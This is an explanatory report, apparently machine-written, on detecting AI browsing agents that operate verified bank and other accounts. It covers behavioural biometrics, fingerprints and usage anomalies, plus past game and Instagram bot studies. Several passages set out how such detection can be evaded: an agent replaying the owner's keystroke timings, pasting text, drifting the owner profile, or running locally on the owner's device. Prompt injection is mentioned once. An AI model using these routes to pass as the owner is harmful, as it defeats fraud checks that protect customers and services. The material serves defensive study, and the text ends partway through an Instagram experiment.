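# Detecting that a verified account is operated by software rather than its verified owner

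## What has to be told apart, and how mistakes are counted

A verified account is one whose holder has proved a real identity to the service that runs it, for example with a document or a bank check. This proof does not establish who or what uses the account afterwards. AI companies now sell browsing agents, programs in which a language model decides what to click and type in a real web browser, and an owner can have one operate their verified account. To notice this after login, a service has three sources of evidence: how the user types and points, what the device and browser look like, and how the account's activity compares with its past.

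A bank customer logs in on her laptop with a password and a code from her phone, then tells an agent in the same browser to pay the electricity bill. The agent opens the payments page, fills in the amount and submits the form. The bank receives all of this from a laptop she has used for years, over her home connection, in a session she opened herself. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, said on a conference panel covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that setting up agents that worked had taken him only some ten minutes. He did not expect Truist to notice that the agents, rather than he, were acting. He was guessing, not reporting a test result, but his guess is reasonable given how these agents work.

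### Software, owner, permission

An alarm on the customer's session could concern any of three questions: whether a program produced the clicks and keystrokes (the software question), whether the verified owner is at the controls (the owner question), and whether the owner agreed to what is happening (the permission question). When the customer's agent pays the electricity bill, a program is acting without the owner at the controls but with the owner's permission. A thief's agent differs only in lacking that permission. When a thief types by hand with a stolen password, no program is involved, but the owner is absent and has not agreed. A detector that separated people from programs perfectly would therefore stop the customer's agent and let the hand-typing thief through. If it instead compared behaviour perfectly with the owner's habits, it would stop all three, but the bank would still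 not know which of them it had good reason to stop.

Delegated use is the use of an account by software with the owner's consent. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told the same panel that a bank has to confirm four things: that it has the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission to act, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. An agent with permission to act can still do something the customer didn't intend. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for the agent built into the Chrome browser, warns that the agent might complete a purchase without the user's permission. It also warns of prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions that trick the agent into acting for someone else. In both cases the owner has approved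 the agent but not the act, and the typing and the device may not change when the agent goes beyond what the owner approved. A service may also forbid delegated use that the owner allows. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that most banks' guidelines require humans to log in to their own accounts.

The difficulty of each question depends on the account's history. If a person has used the account for years before an agent enters it, the service can hold an owner profile, a stored model of that owner's usual behaviour, and compare new behaviour with it. This comparison can help the service judge whether software is operating the account and whether the operator is the owner. Judging whether the owner gave permission is harder, because an agent engaged by the owner and one engaged by a thief may be the same commercial product and would depart from the profile in the same way. One bank executive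 told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish agents from one another and to tell whether the customer had authorised them.

When owner and agent share an account, it also becomes hard to tell whether the owner is operating it. They may use it on different days, or take turns within one logged-in session, called a mixed session. Product design encourages taking turns. Chrome's agent has "Take over task" and "Give back task" buttons, and Google says the agent may ask the owner to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) describes the same handover of payments for another Google assistant, which can work in the user's logged-in accounts. A bank might therefore see human behaviour at the steps it watches most closely and a program's behaviour everywhere else. Averaging over the whole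 session blurs the two, while judging each short stretch separately leaves few keystrokes to go on. An owner profile that keeps updating itself can also absorb the agent's habits until the agent matches it.

Some accounts have no human history: a person passes the identity check, and software runs the account from the first day. The service has no profile of the owner's behaviour, and any profile it builds will come from the software, so every later session will fit. Behaviour therefore cannot show whether the owner is operating the account. The service can still check whether software is operating it, but only by comparing the account with people in general. The US standards agency NIST covers willing owners in a single sentence of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025): subscribers sometimes collude with attackers on purpose, and "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective"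 to prevent it.

### How a browsing agent acts

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, describe a loop that browsing agents share. The user gives an instruction; the agent looks at the page as it stands, works out what to do next, does it, and takes the result into its following decision. With the electricity bill it goes roughly like this:

1. The program around the model captures the bank's page, as an image or as code, and sends it to the model with the customer's instruction.
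2. The model returns a tool call, a short structured command such as a click on the "Pay" button.
3. The program carries out the command through an automation interface, the programming channel through which software controls a browser.
4. The page changes, the program captures it again, and the loop repeats until the model judges the task complete.

The two dominant automation interfaces, named in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), are Playwright, a library for automating browsers, and the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a lower-level channel into Chrome and related browsers. According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), the agent tools Browser Use, Stagehand and Skyvern, along with most browser tools built on the LangChain toolkit, act through Playwright or a nearly identical path. Anthropic's browser extension controls the page through a Chrome permission named "debugger",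 which, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, lets it click buttons, type text and take screenshots. Many agents that run on different models may leave the same trace, because the trace comes from the channel they share. A revision of that channel could therefore remove the trace from all of them at once.

Agents also differ in what they observe. Some read screenshots; Kang and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents of Anthropic and Google in this group. These agents find a button by its appearance and position, and may have to scroll down and look again if it lies below the visible part of the page. Others, such as Browser Use, read the Document Object Model, the browser's structured representation of everything on the page. They can find the button before it comes into view, and can also read text that a human visitor would never see. A variant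 reads the accessibility tree, a compact list of the page's labelled buttons, links and fields. Hybrid agents combine these sources.

What an agent reads affects what a website can record, since an agent that already has a button's location needs to explore the page less. But how an agent reads a page and how it acts on it are separate design choices. Skyvern reads mainly screenshots and acts through Playwright, so a scroll that reveals it as software may result from either choice.

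For a bank, where the browser runs matters more than how the agent reads the page. A cloud agent, such as ChatGPT Agent or Manus, uses a browser on its provider's machines, so it reaches the account from a computer and network that the owner has probably never used. A local agent uses a browser on the owner's own computer, as an extension or a built-in feature. Only the browser has to be local. In Chrome's auto browse, for example, the actions happen on the user's device while the model runs in the cloud (9to5Google, 2026). The list of products changes quickly. OpenAI's Atlas browser, one of the local agents that Wang and colleagues tested, was scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, which pointed users to a desktop app and a Chrome extension.

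A local agent appears to a website as the owner's device because the site's scripts run in the owner's browser and read that machine's screen, fonts and processor. In tests, Wang and colleagues found that local agents' fingerprints largely reflected the computers they ran on. Many agents also use browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, so the line that identifies the browser to the website is generic. The network address is also the owner's, since the traffic leaves through the home connection.

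Software acting in the owner's browser can use the owner's login. A session, as NIST defines it, exists between the service and the software that the subscriber is running, and the two are linked by a shared secret, usually kept in a browser cookie. According to Anthropic's documentation, its agent shares the browser's login state and can access any site the user is already signed into. Newer schemes cryptographically tie the session secret to the device, which protects against cookie theft, but a local agent can use the session without stealing the cookie.

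Stronger login checks do not show whether the owner or software operates the account afterwards. When Anthropic's agent meets a login page or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots), it pauses and asks the person to deal with it. The password manager 1Password can also fill in the login for an agent after the owner approves with a biometric check. In both cases the right person has passed the test. NIST also requires services to repeat authentication periodically to confirm that the subscriber is still present, but an owner sitting beside the agent can pass that test too and hand the task back. This report therefore covers the evidence a service can gather after login checks succeed, rather than the checks themselves.

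### Three families of signal

NIST calls gathering such evidence session monitoring, "sometimes called continuous authentication". It means checking repeatedly during a session that the user is still the owner. NIST's guidelines permit it but don't require it. Its stated purpose is to detect possible fraud, which is narrower than detecting software. The characteristics listed in the guidelines fall into three groups.

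Interaction biometrics are measurements of how someone types, moves a pointer, scrolls or touches a screen. A script on the page records each event with its time, and a detector uses the record to compute, for instance, how long each key was held down and how long the gap was before the next one. It can then compare the result with people in general, which addresses the software question, or with the owner profile, which addresses the owner question. Using the same measurements for both is one reason the two questions are easily confused. These methods need interaction to measure, however, and ordinary people produce less of it than one might expect. A form filled in instantly, for example, is weak evidence of an agent, because Chrome has for years filled in addresses and card details automatically (Google, *The new era of browsing*).

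Device and session fingerprints describe the equipment. A browser fingerprint is the combination of browser, device and system properties that a website can read, such as screen resolution, time zone and installed fonts. A network fingerprint comes from which encryption methods the client offers when it opens a connection and how it arranges the technical headers of its requests. The internet address and the location it implies also belong in this category. This evidence can expose a cloud agent, or a simple bot that claims to be Chrome but doesn't connect the way Chrome does. It is little help in detecting a local agent in the owner's usual browser, because the equipment is the owner's.

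Usage-pattern anomalies are departures from an account's usual timing, sequence or volume of actions. A service can look for them in its own logs, without measuring keystrokes. Heavy use of some agent features could produce noticeable anomalies. Anthropic's extension can run a task at the same hour every day and keep working while the owner is in another tab, and Google allows subscribers on its most expensive plan up to 200 multi-step tasks a day. Light use might produce no anomaly. Google's testers, for example, had the agent check whether their bills were paid and manage their subscriptions, which they would otherwise have done themselves, on the same sites and perhaps as often. People also break their own patterns when they travel, change jobs or buy a phone.

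### Counting mistakes

A typical detector gives each session a score and flags the session if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the service. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine human sessions that the detector flags as software or as an impostor. The miss rate is the share of software-driven or impostor sessions that it accepts as the owner's. The table uses invented numbers for a test with 1,000 human sessions and 100 agent sessions. A higher score means the session looks more like software.

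| Threshold | Human sessions flagged (of 1,000) | False alarm rate | Agent sessions accepted (of 100) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 20% | 1 | 1% |
| 60 | 50 | 5% | 5 | 5% |
| 80 | 10 | 1% | 30 | 30% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. At 60 the two error rates are equal, and their shared value, here 5%, is called the equal error rate. Researchers like it because it summarizes a detector in one number. But a service can use a different threshold. A bank that is especially worried about locking out customers would rather choose 80, even though 30 of the 100 agents would then pass. The bank could not work out that miss rate from the equal error rate alone.

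Each rate has its own denominator, so a false alarm rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of alarms are false. At threshold 60 the detector raises 145 alarms, of which 50, about a third, fall on real people. That share grows when agents are rarer than in this test. Accuracy, the share of all sessions that the detector classifies correctly, can be high even when the detector misses many agents. At threshold 80 it is 96%, although the detector misses nearly a third of the agents, and a detector that never flagged anyone would still reach 91%.

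The counts also depend on what the test is meant to detect. Suppose that 90 of the 100 agent sessions were delegated use. At threshold 60 the detector catches 95 agent sessions, so at least 85 of those were delegated by the owner. These are correct detections if the goal is to detect software, but they are false alarms for a service that is only trying to stop unauthorised use. The false alarm rate omits them because it counts only human sessions. Under any of these definitions, no single label is correct for a mixed session, so an experiment has to split it into stretches and label each one, or leave it out.

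These rates describe the sessions tested and may not carry over to others. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which uses people, devices, tasks or agents that were absent from the training data. Without one, researchers might not notice that a detector has learned to associate a certain screen size and set of fonts with agents simply because every agent in the experiment ran on the same laptop. That detector would do very well on further sessions from that laptop but would not help detect an agent running on the customer's laptop.

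## Recognising the owner by typing, pointing and browsing habits

To judge from typing whether a customer is at the keyboard, a bank needs earlier samples of her typing for comparison. Subash, Song and colleagues, in *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems*, trace this approach to Gaines, who in 1980 developed the first automated system for recognising people by their keystrokes. Researchers have since tested owner profiles on very large groups, but with other people as the impostors. Those tests help assess how well a profile detects a thief who types by hand. How far they apply to a browsing agent depends on how the profile works.

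### From keystrokes to a score

To build a profile, the service first collects samples of behaviour when it has good reason to think the owner is at the controls, a step called enrolment. A script can measure key hold times, gaps between keys and pointer movement without special permission from the browser. Pointer speed is the distance between two recorded positions divided by the time between them. A simple measure of curvature is the length of the pointer's path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. A path of 600 pixels between points 500 pixels apart has a score of 1.2, and a straight path has a score of 1.

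The profile stores the owner's usual values and how much each of them varies. A common way to compare new typing with it is the scaled Manhattan distance, the simplest of four methods that Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, tested. It takes the difference between each new measurement $x_i$ and the owner's mean $m_i$, divides it by the owner's usual variation $v_i$, and adds up the results:

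$$D = \sum_i \frac{|x_i - m_i|}{v_i}$$

In this invented example, an owner types the word "pay" five times at enrolment and holds the P key for 80, 85, 95, 105 and 110 milliseconds. Her mean hold time is 95 milliseconds, and her samples differ from it by 10 on average. The table gives the mean and average difference for the other keys and the gaps between keys, followed by two later samples, one from the owner and one from a stranger.

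| Measurement (ms) | Owner's mean | Usual variation | Owner, later | Scaled difference | Stranger | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold P | 95 | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 120 | 2.5 |
| Gap P to A | 130 | 20 | 150 | 1.0 | 90 | 2.0 |
| Hold A | 105 | 10 | 98 | 0.7 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Gap A to Y | 160 | 40 | 200 | 1.0 | 120 | 1.0 |
| Hold Y | 90 | 10 | 93 | 0.3 | 110 | 2.0 |
| **Distance** | | | | **3.5** | | **10.0** |

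With a threshold of 6, the service accepts the owner and rejects the stranger. Both of the stranger's gaps differ from the owner's by 40 milliseconds, but the difference counts half as much between A and Y because the owner's own timing is irregular there.

One word is weak evidence, so a service using continuous authentication can keep a running score. After each word, it might add 70% of the old score to 30% of the new distance. If the owner's score is 3.5 and a stranger takes over with words at a distance of 10, the score rises to 5.45 after one word and about 6.8 after two, which crosses the threshold. This smoothing keeps one clumsy word from the owner from setting off an alarm. It also lets someone type a single word and hand back the keyboard unnoticed, which is a weakness in a mixed session.

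Many newer systems replace the hand-made sum with a neural network. Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021), in *TypeNet*, describe a network that turns a stretch of typing into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that work like coordinates. For every keystroke the network receives the hold time, three intervals between that key and its neighbour, and the identity of the key. During training it sees three samples at a time: two from the same person (A and P) and one from somebody else (N). It incurs a penalty of

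$$L = \max\{0,\; d^2(A,P) - d^2(A,N) + 1.5\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. If the squared distance is 0.4 between the two samples from one person and 1.2 to the other person's sample, the penalty is 0.7. It disappears only when the other person's sample is farther away by at least 1.5. Training therefore pulls each person's samples together and pushes different people apart.

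After training, the network stays fixed, so a bank does not have to train a model for each customer. To enrol a new customer, the bank would run her samples through the network and store the embeddings. It would then score a later sample by its average distance from those embeddings and again compare the score with a threshold.

### What the large typing tests found

Acien and colleagues trained the physical-keyboard version of TypeNet on typing from 68,000 people and tested it on different people. Participants memorised short English sentences and typed them as quickly and accurately as they could. With 1,000 test subjects and five enrolment samples of 50 keystrokes each, the equal error rate was 2.2%. A touchscreen version reached 9.2%. Older methods had needed about 10,000 keystrokes for a profile, compared with 250 here, and another 1,000 for each check. Adding enrolment samples helped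 more than lengthening them. With 50-keystroke samples, going from one enrolment sample to ten cut the error from 5.4% to 1.6%, whereas tripling the length of each sample, with five enrolled, cut it only from 2.2% to 1.7%.

The desktop network performed much worse on typing from less controlled settings. The table shows its results on three collections of keyboard data, without retraining.

| Collection | How people typed | Equal error rate |
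|---|---|---|
| Aalto | Memorised sentences, 15 per person | 2.2% |
| Buffalo | Free answers to questions, three sessions over 28 days | 7.6% |
| Clarkson II | Whatever they happened to type over 2.5 years | 26.8% |
| Clarkson II, with more data per person | As above | 17.2% |

Of the three datasets, Clarkson II is the closest to how customers ordinarily use a computer. Part of the gap exists because the network was not trained on such data. The people who collected it got error rates of around 10% when they trained and tested on it themselves, though that is still several times the headline figure. A bill payment may also require only an amount and a reference number, which take far fewer keystrokes than the 50 in a TypeNet sample.

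Phones also make recognition harder. The network trained on desktop typing had an equal error rate of 13.7% on touchscreens, and the network trained on touchscreen typing had a rate of 21.4% on keyboards, so Acien and colleagues suggested separate models for each kind of device. They also cite an experiment by Crawford and Ahmadzadeh in which recognising phone users across sitting, standing and walking worked only slightly better than guessing.

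Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) later set up *KVC-onGoing*, a public contest that let research teams compare systems on the Aalto data under one protocol. The desktop task had 15,000 test subjects, none of whom appeared in the development data. For each subject, a system compared five enrolment samples with ten further samples from the same person and twenty from other people, half of whom shared the subject's gender and age group. The best system reached an equal error rate of 3.33%.

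A bank would probably want a stricter setting. When the best system's threshold let through 1% of impostor samples (the miss rate), it rejected 11.96% of genuine ones (the false alarm rate). At a miss rate of 0.1%, it rejected 44.17%. A false alarm rate of 12% per sentence would be unworkable if every rejection set off an alarm, because a genuine owner would have a 72% chance of at least one alarm over ten sentences, assuming independent errors. A running score reduces the problem but reacts more slowly.

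These results predate the current browsing agents, and the test conditions favoured the systems. Each participant typed the 15 sentences one after another on a single device. The enrolment and test samples were therefore typed on the same keyboard, in the same seat and in the same mood, and a system may have gained some of its accuracy by recognising the keyboard rather than the person. Stragapede and colleagues list the short interval between samples and the lack of testing across devices among their limitations. They add that people who choose to take an online typing test may not be typical. Neither TypeNet nor the contest used pointer movement, so the error rates apply to typing alone.

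### Owners whom the average hides

A false alarm rate of 5% could mean that the system rejects each of 100 owners in one session out of twenty, or that it always rejects five of them and never rejects the other 95. In the second case, those five owners cannot use their accounts normally, and trying again will not help them.

A system can also miss the same impostor repeatedly. If its misses are random, a thief who keeps typing will probably fail a later check. But if it misses him because he types much like the owner, it will keep missing him however often it checks. Much of the appeal of continuous authentication is that repeated checks give more chances to catch an impostor, and they help much less in this second case.

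Published figures suggest that errors are uneven across people. In TypeNet's best desktop setting, Acien and colleagues report an average error of 1.2% with a standard deviation of up to 4.1 points. Error rates can't fall below zero, so a spread that large would put most people near zero and a few far above the average. The corresponding touchscreen figures are 6.3% and up to 9.2 points. Errors also differ between groups. The best system in the contest was right in 96.77% of keyboard comparisons for men aged 18 to 26 and 94.42% for women aged 45 to 79, giving error rates of about 3.2% and 5.6%. Stragapede and colleagues consider such gaps small compared with those in face recognition, but not negligible. Group averages can still hide individuals whom the system nearly always gets wrong.

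One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each owner, looser for people whose typing varies a lot and tighter for very regular typists. In the contest, this lowered the best system's equal error rate from 3.33% to 0.77%. But the organisers computed each person's best threshold from the same scores they used to measure the error, including the impostors' scores. A bank has samples from the owner but not from a future thief, so 0.77% is a best case.

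TypeNet's 2.2% is also an average of individual error rates. When the organisers entered an adapted version of TypeNet in the desktop contest, its error rate was 2.71% by that measure and 6.76% with one threshold for everybody. The second figure is the better guide for a service that applies the same threshold to all its customers.

### Drift, and the trouble with updating

People's typing changes over time, so a stored profile may become less accurate. Parkinson and colleagues measured this decline using recordings of 85 people who typed 40 passwords of six to twelve characters, four times each in a weekly session, for eight weeks. They tested four methods on people absent from the training data and did not update the profiles between enrolment and test. Equal error rates ranged from 14.6% to 27.2% with no time gap and from 25.5% to 37.1% after seven weeks. Every method got worse as the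 gap grew, but their ranking stayed the same.

The starting errors are far higher than in the sentence tests, probably in part because a password has so few keystrokes. Parkinson and colleagues also did little tuning of their two neural networks and regard those results as a lower limit on what such networks can do. The rise in errors over time is a more reliable finding because it appeared in every fold of the data. They attribute it to practice, variation in movement and incidental changes in people's surroundings. The data cover only eight weeks, so the effect over years of use is unknown.

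*Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) reports a much better result, an equal error rate of 3.77%, for a system designed to follow drift. However, the recordings date from 2009, and all 133 people typed the same 16-character phrase, about 57 times each on average. These conditions differ too much from those of the eight-week test to attribute the improvement to the drift model.

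Parkinson and colleagues cite several systems that update themselves as behaviour changes, by retraining continuously, by adjusting the profile and the threshold together, or by first detecting that a change has occurred. Subash and colleagues therefore went too far when they concluded, from a review of 81 papers, that current keystroke and mouse systems cannot adapt to such changes. Systems that update themselves must still judge which new samples belong to the owner.

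In the "pay" example, a service might move each stored mean a tenth of the way towards every sample it accepts. After the owner's later sample, her mean for the P key would go from 95 to 95.5 milliseconds. A sample from anyone else that scores just under the threshold also moves the profile, so the next such sample fits slightly better. Repeated updates could gradually shift the profile towards an agent's habits. A stricter threshold for updates than for access would slow this shift, but it would also exclude larger changes in the owner's own behaviour, which the updates are meant to capture.

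The alternative is to re-enrol the owner at intervals, as Parkinson and colleagues recommend for managing drift. The bank would ask for a strong login check and then record new typing. This works only if the owner does the typing herself, and passing the check does not prove that she did, as the examples of agents that pause at login pages to let the owner log in show.

### Recognition by browsing habits

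Habits that last longer than typing rhythm may offer a steadier profile. In *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025) studied which websites people visit, using records from an average of 150,000 daily users over two years. They were concerned with privacy, and asked whether a company that tracks people across the web could use a user's browsing habits to recognise her after she deletes her cookies or gets a new internet address.

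These studies usually represent a person as a list of website domains and how often the person visits each. A tracker then looks for the old list that best matches a new one. Crichton and colleagues found that these lists were fairly distinctive and changed slowly, over months to years. Matching worked best with 15 to 25 browsing sessions for the old list and 10 to 15 for the new one, and under good conditions it identified the right user in 71.5% of cases. Even within the first 60 seconds of browsing, users lost 78 to 85% of their anonymity, by the study's measure. Oliveira, Yang and colleagues found in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* that the four most visited domains were enough to identify 95% of people, and they re-identified 80% from one slice of time to the next.

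These figures measure how well the method picks one person out of a crowd, and 71.5% is impressive for that task. A bank needs to confirm a claimed identity, for which the same rate would not be impressive. The more serious obstacle is that a bank has less data. A tracker with code on many websites sees a large part of someone's browsing, while a bank sees only what she does at the bank. It can still build a profile from details such as which pages she opens, in what order and on which days, but the study did not test whether habits within a single service are equally distinctive.

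Even with better data, browsing habits may not distinguish an owner from her agent, because they largely reflect her interests and obligations, which the agent also serves. If she has always paid the electricity bill at the start of the month and now tells an agent to do it, the agent will visit the same site for the same purpose at about the same time. Her habit profile could therefore still match, even though software does all the clicking. Such profiles are better suited to detecting a thief, who uses the account for different purposes.

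### When the impostor is an agent

The impostors in the typing tests were other participants typing in their own manner, not programs. The false alarm rate depends on the owner's behaviour and the threshold, so it also applies to a service trying to detect agents, provided that its customers type under similar conditions. But the miss rate depends on the impostor. A system that accepts 1% of human impostors may accept none of one agent's sessions and nearly all of another's.

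In the "pay" example, if a program presses and releases each key within 5 milliseconds, the three hold times alone produce a distance of 27.5, far over the threshold of 6. But no person types that fast, so the service could have recognised the program without an owner profile. The profile helps when software imitates human delays in general, because the software then resembles a stranger and the service can reject it as one. The profile is useless against software that replays the owner's own timings, because the distance falls to nearly zero. An agent in the owner's browser could in principle collect those timings from the same events that the bank's script reads.

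A neural network is harder to predict here than a sum of differences. It is trained to separate people from one another, and nothing in that training determines whether it will place a program's typing far from every owner's or close to some. A commercial agent would probably type in much the same way in every account, so if the network placed its typing close to that of certain owners, it would pass as those owners every time and as the others never. A bank can buy the common agents, record them and check each owner's threshold against the recordings, which it cannot do with thieves. It would have to repeat the check whenever a product changed.

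Some agents avoid the comparison altogether by pasting text into a field, which leaves no hold times and no gaps. The bank then has to settle what an absence of typing means:

- It can leave the running score where it was. The owner's typing at the start of the session then keeps the score at 3.5 while the agent fills in the payment.
- It can count the absence as a mismatch. That catches the agent, along with every customer who uses a password manager, lets the browser fill in her address or copies an account number from an invoice.
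- It can let its confidence fade with time and ask the owner to authenticate again. A customer who is merely reading her statement will then face extra checks, which will not stop an owner who is sitting beside her agent.

The profile could also include how often the owner pastes. A pasted amount would be unusual for someone who types every amount by hand, but would mean very little for someone who already relies on automatic filling. In both cases the bank can tell that something has changed, but not whether software or a new habit of the owner's is responsible. NIST describes the purpose of session monitoring as detecting possible fraud, which leaves open how the bank should treat a customer who has started to use an agent.

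None of the studies described here tested whether an owner profile can detect an agent in the owner's own browser, so it remains unclear how much of this matters in practice. TypeNet, the contest and the eight-week password study all compared people with people, and Acien and colleagues mention bot detection only as a future use of their system. Kang and colleagues included AI agents, but they sorted visits by type (six agents, human visitors and conventional crawlers) and did not compare an agent with the stored behaviour of the person whose account it was using.

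The experiment would be straightforward. Researchers would enrol owners over several weeks, then have each of them give ordinary tasks to an agent on the same computer, including some sessions in which the owner and agent take turns. They would keep some agents out of the training data and report errors for each owner. They would also need to keep periods without typing in the data. Parkinson and colleagues removed nearly 5% of their samples because people had left them incomplete or gone back to correct something, which is reasonable in a study of typing rhythm. In a test of agents, similar cleaning could remove every field that the agent had pasted.

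## Game and Instagram accounts run by software with the owner's consent

People let software operate their accounts long before language models could use a browser. Players of online games used programs to collect virtual money, Instagram users gave their passwords to companies that promised followers, and some LinkedIn members used browser extensions that copied other members' profiles. These accounts belonged to real people, whether or not the service had verified their identities, so they offer some evidence on how to detect software that the owner has let into an account.

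All three services prohibited the automation, so the owner's consent made no difference. Their detectors only had to detect whether software was operating the account. A bank whose customers use their own agents may also need to know what the customer permitted, which none of these detectors addressed.

### A bot in World of Warcraft

In World of Warcraft, players control characters who fight monsters and gather treasure. In July 2009, 1,000 units of the game's gold sold for $11.70, so players could make money by having a program play for hours. *Battle of Botcraft* (Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues, 2009) studied Glider, a popular program that did this. Glider ran on the player's computer alongside the ordinary game software, read the character's position from the computer's memory, and sent mouse and keyboard events to the game. The player gave it a list of map coordinates, and it walked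 between them, killing monsters and collecting what they dropped.

Like a local browsing agent, Glider used the owner's machine and ordinary software. The player could pass any login check before starting it. Blizzard, the game's maker, scanned players' computers for known bots, but Glider ran with administrator privileges that helped it evade the scan.

Gianvecchio and colleagues looked at the input instead. They recorded 55 hours of play by 30 people, 27 of whom played in a laboratory, and 40 hours of play by Glider under ten different configurations. Their recorder checked the mouse and keyboard about 64 times a second. They then grouped the raw events into actions such as a keystroke, a click, a pointer movement or a drag. The bot's actions differed from people's in several ways:

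| Measurement | Glider | People |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive keystrokes less than 0.1 seconds apart | 16.2% | 3.2% |
| Keys held for less than 0.12 seconds | 36.9% | 3.9% |
| Pointer movements in a perfectly straight line | 81.7% | 14.1% |
| Drags completed within 0.3 seconds | 100% | 56.6% |

Glider also pressed keys at intervals of 1 or 5.5 seconds unusually often, probably because it checked the character's position on a timer. None of these measurements alone would have been enough to tell Glider from a person, because people sometimes move the pointer in a straight line and most of Glider's key presses were not especially short.

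The detector therefore combined them in a neural network. For each action, the network received eight values: the type of action, its duration, the distance the pointer travelled, the straight-line distance between its start and end points, the ratio of those distances, the speed, the direction, and the key or button used. The network took four consecutive actions at a time and returned a score from 0 (a person) to 1 (a bot). After nine scores, the system classified the player as a bot if most of them exceeded 0.75.

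A single score recognised 92.6% of the bot's blocks of actions and wrongly flagged 1.5% of people's. With the same threshold, voting across nine scores recognised the bot in 99.8% of decisions and flagged none of the 30 players. Each decision needed 36 actions, which took 39.6 seconds on average, excluding idle periods of more than ten seconds.

The system might give false alarms on new data, because Gianvecchio and colleagues chose the threshold and the number of votes from the same results that they reported, picking the smallest number of votes that gave no false alarms. With 11 or 13 votes, the system wrongly flagged people in about 0.1% of decisions. A player who is active for ten hours faces about 900 decisions, so at that rate the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60% if errors were independent. A game company could wait for repeated alarms before banning anyone, but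 this would not protect a player whose ordinary style resembled the bot's.

The network was tested on people it had never trained on. The test was weaker for bots, because the researchers left out only one Glider configuration at a time, so the network had already trained on the same program under the other nine. A smaller experiment on another game, Diablo 2, used a bot built from a general scripting tool and better indicates how the method handles an unfamiliar bot. Without retraining, the network recognised this bot 86.4% of the time and again flagged none of the five people who played. The 86.4% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the threshold to get the best result, but the network still recognised a different program in a game with different controls.

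The detector's success depended on how crudely these programs moved the mouse. Gianvecchio and colleagues expected that a determined developer could build a bot that escaped detection, but argued that this would take a lot of work. A recording of a person playing would not adapt to a changing game, and imitating each measurement separately would require more than 40 statistical models and still miss the relations between the measurements. A bot could also withhold the input data, so they proposed a rule, "no user-input, no game", under which the server would disconnect any player whose program did not send it. On a bank's payment form, the same rule would also lock out customers who paste or autofill.

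The players and the bot also used separate characters, and nobody handed the controls back and forth. If the owner made 20 of the 36 actions during the 40-second decision time and the bot made the other 16, most of the nine scores could come from the owner, and the vote would then go in her favour.

Some game researchers tried to recognise bots from what the character did rather than from how the player moved the mouse. The server could use its own logs for this, but detection was slower. Gianvecchio and colleagues cite a method based on characters' movement paths that took between 12 and 60 minutes to detect a bot, and another, based on how often players performed each action, that needed at least 15 minutes and found only 36% of bots on average. Usage patterns take time to appear, but the delay was acceptable in a game where bots ran for hours.

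### Instagram accounts with two operators

The automation services that operated Instagram users' accounts had worked out how Instagram's phone app communicated with its servers, and sent imitations of the app's requests from their own computers. They did not move a pointer or press keys, so Instagram had little choice but to use its logs to detect them. DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018) studied five of these services in *Following Their Footsteps*. Three of the researchers worked at the University of California, San Diego, and two worked at Facebook, Instagram's owner, which gave the group access to data that outsiders rarely see.

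Customers gave the services their Instagram passwords. Three of the services, including Boostgram, used customers' accounts to follow strangers and like their photos, in the hope that some would do the same in return. The other two ran exchanges in which customers' accounts liked or followed each other. The largest exchange, Hublaagram, had about a million customers over 90 days in late 2017. The owners of some 24,000 of its active accounts had paid a one-time fee of $15 so that the service would not use their accounts to like or follow others.

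DeKoven and colleagues created more than 150 accounts to learn what each service's activity looked like, and registered ten for each type of action that each service sold. Nobody used these accounts for anything else, so any action on them had to come from the service. Another 50 accounts, which the researchers did not register with any service, received no likes or follows during the study, so ordinary Instagram users were very unlikely to be responsible for the activity on the registered accounts.

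The researchers then identified the services' other customers by searching Instagram's records for the same combination of characteristics: the type of action, the internet address and network it came from, and further signals that Instagram computes and the paper does not describe. Instagram believed that its signals captured all of a service's activity, but the researchers could not verify this, so the miss rate is unknown and they treated their counts as a lower bound.

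Instagram chose not to block the accounts it found, because their owners were still using them. The researchers instead limited particular actions, and only on the few networks from which the services operated. They set a daily limit for each account on each network. Where ordinary people also used the network, the limit was the 99th percentile of their daily activity, which only the most active 1% exceeded. Where all the traffic came from the services, the researchers set a stricter limit, the 25th percentile of the services' own activity.

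Suppose 99% of ordinary accounts on a shared network follow no more than 60 people a day, and the limit is set at 60. If a service follows 200 people from a customer's account, Instagram can act on the 140 follows above the limit and leave the other 60 alone. Follows the owner makes on her phone usually reach Instagram through a different network and do not count towards the limit. Instagram could therefore restrict the software without deciding who was operating the account at each moment. This would not work with a local agent, which shares the owner's network.

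DeKoven and colleagues set the limit to affect at most 1% of ordinary accounts on a shared network each day. They fixed the limits at the start of each experiment so that a service could not raise them by changing its behaviour. They report only a handful of complaints from legitimate users, whose cases they corrected by hand. Complaints may undercount the users affected, because a person may not notice that a follow has disappeared. The same few very active users may also exceed the limit every day.

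#### Blocking against delayed removal

The researchers next tested how to handle actions above the limit. They divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups. In one group, Instagram blocked the excess actions immediately. In another, it let excess follows go through and removed them a day later. In a control group, it did neither. The experiment ran for six weeks in 2017.

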